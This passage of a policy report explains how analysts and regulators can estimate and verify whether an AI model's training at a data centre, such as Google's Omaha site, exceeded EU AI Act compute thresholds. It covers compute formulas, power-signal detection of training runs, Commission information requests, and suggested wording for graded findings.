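| 7. How much compute did the model take elsewhere? | The developer's records for every stage of training | The total for one site |
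| 8. What total does the law count? | The provider's calculation under the law's own rules | Every operation the chips performed |

Outsiders can often answer the first four questions from images, permits and company announcements. The evidence for the rest is mostly in the developer's records. The last two questions are needed because a developer can split a model's training between sites, and because the European Commission's rules count some operations, such as generating private synthetic data, but exclude others, such as recomputation.

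A conclusion that requires several answers to be right can be unlikely even when each answer is likely. If an analyst is 80% sure of each of four answers, assuming that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8^4, or 41%.

The full list of checks is for someone, such as an inspector or a journalist, who starts from a building and wants to draw a conclusion about a model. Someone who starts from a model can skip most of them, because the EU's threshold applies regardless of where the developer trained the model.

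### An estimate from the model's side

The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens gives a model's training compute without any information about the site. If the developer has disclosed both numbers, the result is an independent check on an estimate from hardware. For an open model, anyone can count the parameters in the published files, but they usually have to trust the developer's figure for the number of tokens.

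Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 H100s. The table compares the training compute calculated from the parameters and tokens with the estimate an analyst would get from the number of chips, assuming a 90-day run at 40% utilisation.

| Method | Calculation | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
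| Detailed count of the model's operations | Also includes the work of relating tokens to one another | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 16-bit rate | 16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 0.4 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 8-bit rate | The same with 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The 16-bit hardware estimate is about a third higher than the simple estimate from parameters and tokens. Most of that gap comes from the assumed duration and utilisation. The two would agree if the run had lasted 68 days at 40% utilisation, or 90 days at 30%. A smaller part comes from operations that the simple formula omits. There are few of these here because only about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts, of around 131,000 tokens. Broken chips explain very little of the gap. GPUs failed about every three hours during the Llama 3 run, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the resulting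 loss of utilisation was about 1%.

All four totals are above 10^25 FLOP, so the gap doesn't affect the comparison with the EU's threshold. It could matter for the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, which the 8-bit hardware estimate slightly exceeds. An analyst who took the 8-bit rate from a catalogue without checking how Meta trained the model could wrongly conclude that the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The estimate from parameters and tokens avoids this error because it doesn't depend on numerical precision.

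A larger gap between the methods can reveal a bad assumption. The model in the European Commission's example of 370,000 H100-hours had only about a billion parameters. For the formula to give the Commission's total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which assumes 50% utilisation, the developer would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens:

6.5 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^14

That is three times 36 trillion, the largest number of tokens in the Commission's other examples. Probably either the utilisation was far below 50% or the chip-hours included other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from. The difference could matter legally, because training on 10 trillion tokens would take only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

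Erben and colleagues say the two methods usually agree within a factor of two, even when an analyst has to guess some of the inputs. They suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider has misreported. A provider could still give false figures that agree with each other. Without access to the hardware, the regulator could only compare those figures with other sources.

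The simple formula covers only the training that the analyst includes. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any private synthetic data need separate calculations. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B are good evidence that its training passed 10^25 FLOP, but the formula can't show which building it was trained in.

### Can power readings show training?

When many chips train a model in step, they alternate between computing and exchanging results. They draw less power during the exchange, so the whole site's power use can rise and fall about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm.

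The study had no readings from a real facility, so it used synthetic ones from a model adapted from research on grid stability. In these simulations, a training run alternates between computing and synchronising, repeating the cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The chips compute for 55% to 80% of each cycle, and their power drops by about 30% while they synchronise. Running finished models also makes power fluctuate, but without a steady rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

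The rhythm of a real training run drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or when the network is congested. The detector therefore has to follow a moving frequency. It splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stands out in each frame. It then searches for the sequence of frequencies with the highest score:

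score = average over the frames of (strength of the chosen frequency − penalty for changing frequency)

A training run scores highly because one strong frequency stays the same or changes slowly. Random fluctuations also produce strong frequencies, but these jump from frame to frame, and each jump lowers the score.

The detector caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator wasn't trying to hide, with its alarm set to go off in 1% of five-minute periods when the main workload was inference. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% once the rhythm drifted by about 0.4 Hz.

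A simple meter is enough, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Even accurate electricity bills or tables of hourly consumption are therefore useless for this purpose.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, a site without a large training run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the scores over a whole day and required much stronger evidence before raising an alarm. This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They also tried eight ways an operator might disguise a run. The most effective one escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but in small experiments it nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same performance. Equipment that smooths a site's power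 draw can also weaken the signal.

The results are promising, but nobody has yet tested the method at a real data centre. The 30% drop comes from published measurements of data centres and chips, but owners keep facility-wide readings private, so there was nothing to compare the full simulation with. The simulated inference has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues had to design that part themselves. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the signal was barely visible. The rhythm changed the board's draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, or about 0.4%. Kimpson and colleagues argue that a lone chip is the hardest case because it has no other chips to exchange results with. That is plausible, but someone still has to confirm it by measuring a large cluster from outside.

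A site may also run other work alongside training, which can make a training run harder to detect. In Kimpson and colleagues' main simulations, one training run accounted for 90% of the computing load's peak power. Their detector still found every run when that share fell to 20%, the lowest they tested. But final training runs probably took only about 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and a run with that share of a site's computing load would produce a weaker signal than any they simulated.

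Even a correct alarm wouldn't show which model the chips were training. Running finished models on large batches of text can produce a rhythm in power use similar to that of training, and so can a chip's own power controls. Small, permitted training runs would look much like forbidden ones. Readings over several months could show when a long run began and ended, which would help with the fifth question in the table, but they would not give the run's total FLOP.

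### What the Commission can ask for

The European Commission can obtain much better evidence than a satellite company can, but it asks model providers for it, not data centres. When providers notify the Commission under Article 52 of the AI Act, they give the model's total compute and how they estimated it. The Commission's guidelines don't list the place of training among a notification's contents.

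Erben and colleagues had recommended also asking for the number and type of chips for each stage of training, the precision, the expected utilisation, the planned duration and, possibly, network details for runs across several sites. With that information, the Commission could compare a notification with a catalogue entry. Dividing the declared total compute by the duration would give the average rate the run needed. For Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 68 days is an average of 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a site with a lower peak rate could not have trained the model alone in that time.

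The technical documentation that providers keep must also include the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The energy figure could serve as an independent check on the compute, but only if the provider measured it. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider that doesn't know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computational resources used, which would make the check circular.

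If the documentation isn't enough, the European Commission can use *Article 91*, which lets it ask a provider for the documentation and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to cover chip logs and the location of a training run, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. But the Commission can send it only to the provider of a general-purpose model, so it can't use Article 91 to question a building's owner merely because the building looks large enough.

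Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right for the first requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

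Euractiv reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, the physical protection of models, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The requests don't seem to have been about training compute. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported on 1 September that the Commission did not say which companies it had written to.

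The European Commission also learns a good deal informally. It says that its AI Office has held technical discussions with providers since 2025 and regards these discussions as its first tool of choice. Outsiders will see little of this. *Article 52 procedure* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but the Act doesn't require the list to show where the provider trained each model.

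### Energy reports and compute accounting

The Energy Efficiency Directive separately requires operators of data centres in the EU with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use every year. An H100 site needs about 1.2 MW to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, so it would have to report. However, the reports give annual figures for a whole data centre without separating training from other uses, and the public sees only aggregated data. The duty also doesn't apply to sites outside the EU, such as Omaha.

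Cloud companies have more useful records, because they already track which customer had which chips, and for how long, to send bills. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could ask its cloud company for these records as proof of what it told the Commission. Forcing cloud companies to hand them over would be harder, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. The records are also less convincing if the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

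Compute accounting, in which an operator uses a register of its chips' work to rule out a forbidden training run, goes further. The difficult part is proving that the register is true. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check it:

- An inspector could repeat some of the listed jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether the results match.
- Each group of, say, 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but only a slow connection to other chips. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the gradients of a large training run.
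- A secure processor beside each chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which an inspector could compare with the job in the register.

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most of the other methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart say a mutually trusted data centre would be difficult to achieve.

Most of this work aims to show that a large run did not happen, but it is easier to use the same register to show that one did. A developer who wants to prove that it trained a particular model at a site can point to the entries for that run, and an inspector has to check only those. An inspector could answer the fifth and sixth questions in the table directly from the register, but could answer the seventh only if the developer's other sites kept registers too.

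### Where the evidence on Omaha stops

Google's site in Omaha easily passes the capacity test, with an estimated 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. How many of the eight questions can an outsider answer?

One check is whether most of the capacity is operating. Epoch AI was confident by April 2025 that the second building was in use, but it only estimated the third building's opening date, from images taken six weeks earlier. A cautious analyst would therefore leave out the third building, reducing the site from 199,000 to 88,000 H100 equivalents. Using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the two older buildings could still perform 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is 27 times the EU's threshold.

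The answer to the second question is an informed guess. Epoch AI lists four kinds of TPU, but the only document among its listed sources is a draft air permit. The permit gives details of the cooling towers, which are evidence about power but not about chips. Even if the chips in the two older buildings were half as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the total would be 14 times the threshold.

Epoch AI's entry also doesn't describe the network between the buildings. The network would matter for a threshold of 10^27 FLOP but not for one of 10^25, because the first building alone could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on the same assumptions.

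The public evidence is enough to answer the first three questions but not the fourth. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the chips as speculative, and Google could also be using them for its cloud customers or its own products.

Even if Google confirmed that Google DeepMind uses the site, the fifth and sixth questions would remain unanswered. Google has trained at least one Gemini model across several sites, so a statement that it trained a named model at Omaha would not show how much of the training happened there.

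Google's logs could settle all of this. The Commission could ask for them under Article 91 if it needed them to assess one of Google's models. A cloud company's bills would add little at Omaha, because the chip owner and the likely developer are the same company. Power readings from an independent meter could show whether a large run was under way, but someone would have to install the meter, and the readings would not identify the model.

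### Wording for three grades of finding

Sentences such as "the site exceeds the EU threshold" cause much of the confusion about these estimates, because they apply a threshold for models to a building. The table suggests wording for three grades of finding and lists the answers needed to support each one.

| Grade | Questions the analyst must have answered | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Could host | 1 to 3, at least as estimates | "In [period], [site] could perform about [total] FLOP at [precision] and [utilisation]. This is more than [threshold]. We have no evidence that anyone trained such a model there." |
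| Probably hosted | 1 to 6, with a combined probability above one half | "[Developer] probably trained [model] at least partly at [site] between [dates], judging by [evidence]. We estimate the model's total at [range] FLOP, including work elsewhere." |
| Documented | 1 to 8, from records or a statement by someone in a position to know | "According to [source], [developer] trained [model] at [site] between [dates]. Its total under [law] was [total] FLOP, of which [amount] came from this site." |

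For "could host", the analyst should use cautiously low values, not ceilings.

Saying that a site "probably hosted" a model's training requires evidence connecting the two. A large site with a famous tenant is not enough. The conclusion could be reasonable if a rental contract began shortly before the training run, the developer stated the number and type of chips it used, those details matched the site, and few other sites had such chips. Where possible, the model's total training compute should be estimated from information about the model, because the site's capacity is weak evidence of it.

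A "documented" finding should always name its source, because a register that an inspector has checked deserves much more trust than a developer's blog post. The compute figure also has to follow the right counting rules, since a developer may publish only the compute for pre-training. Even then, the finding covers only compute and doesn't show whether the law's other conditions are met.

Omaha belongs in the lowest grade. A careful statement would be: "If Epoch AI's estimates of power and chips are right, the two older buildings at Google's Omaha site could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. This is more than the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. We have no evidence that anyone trained such a model there."
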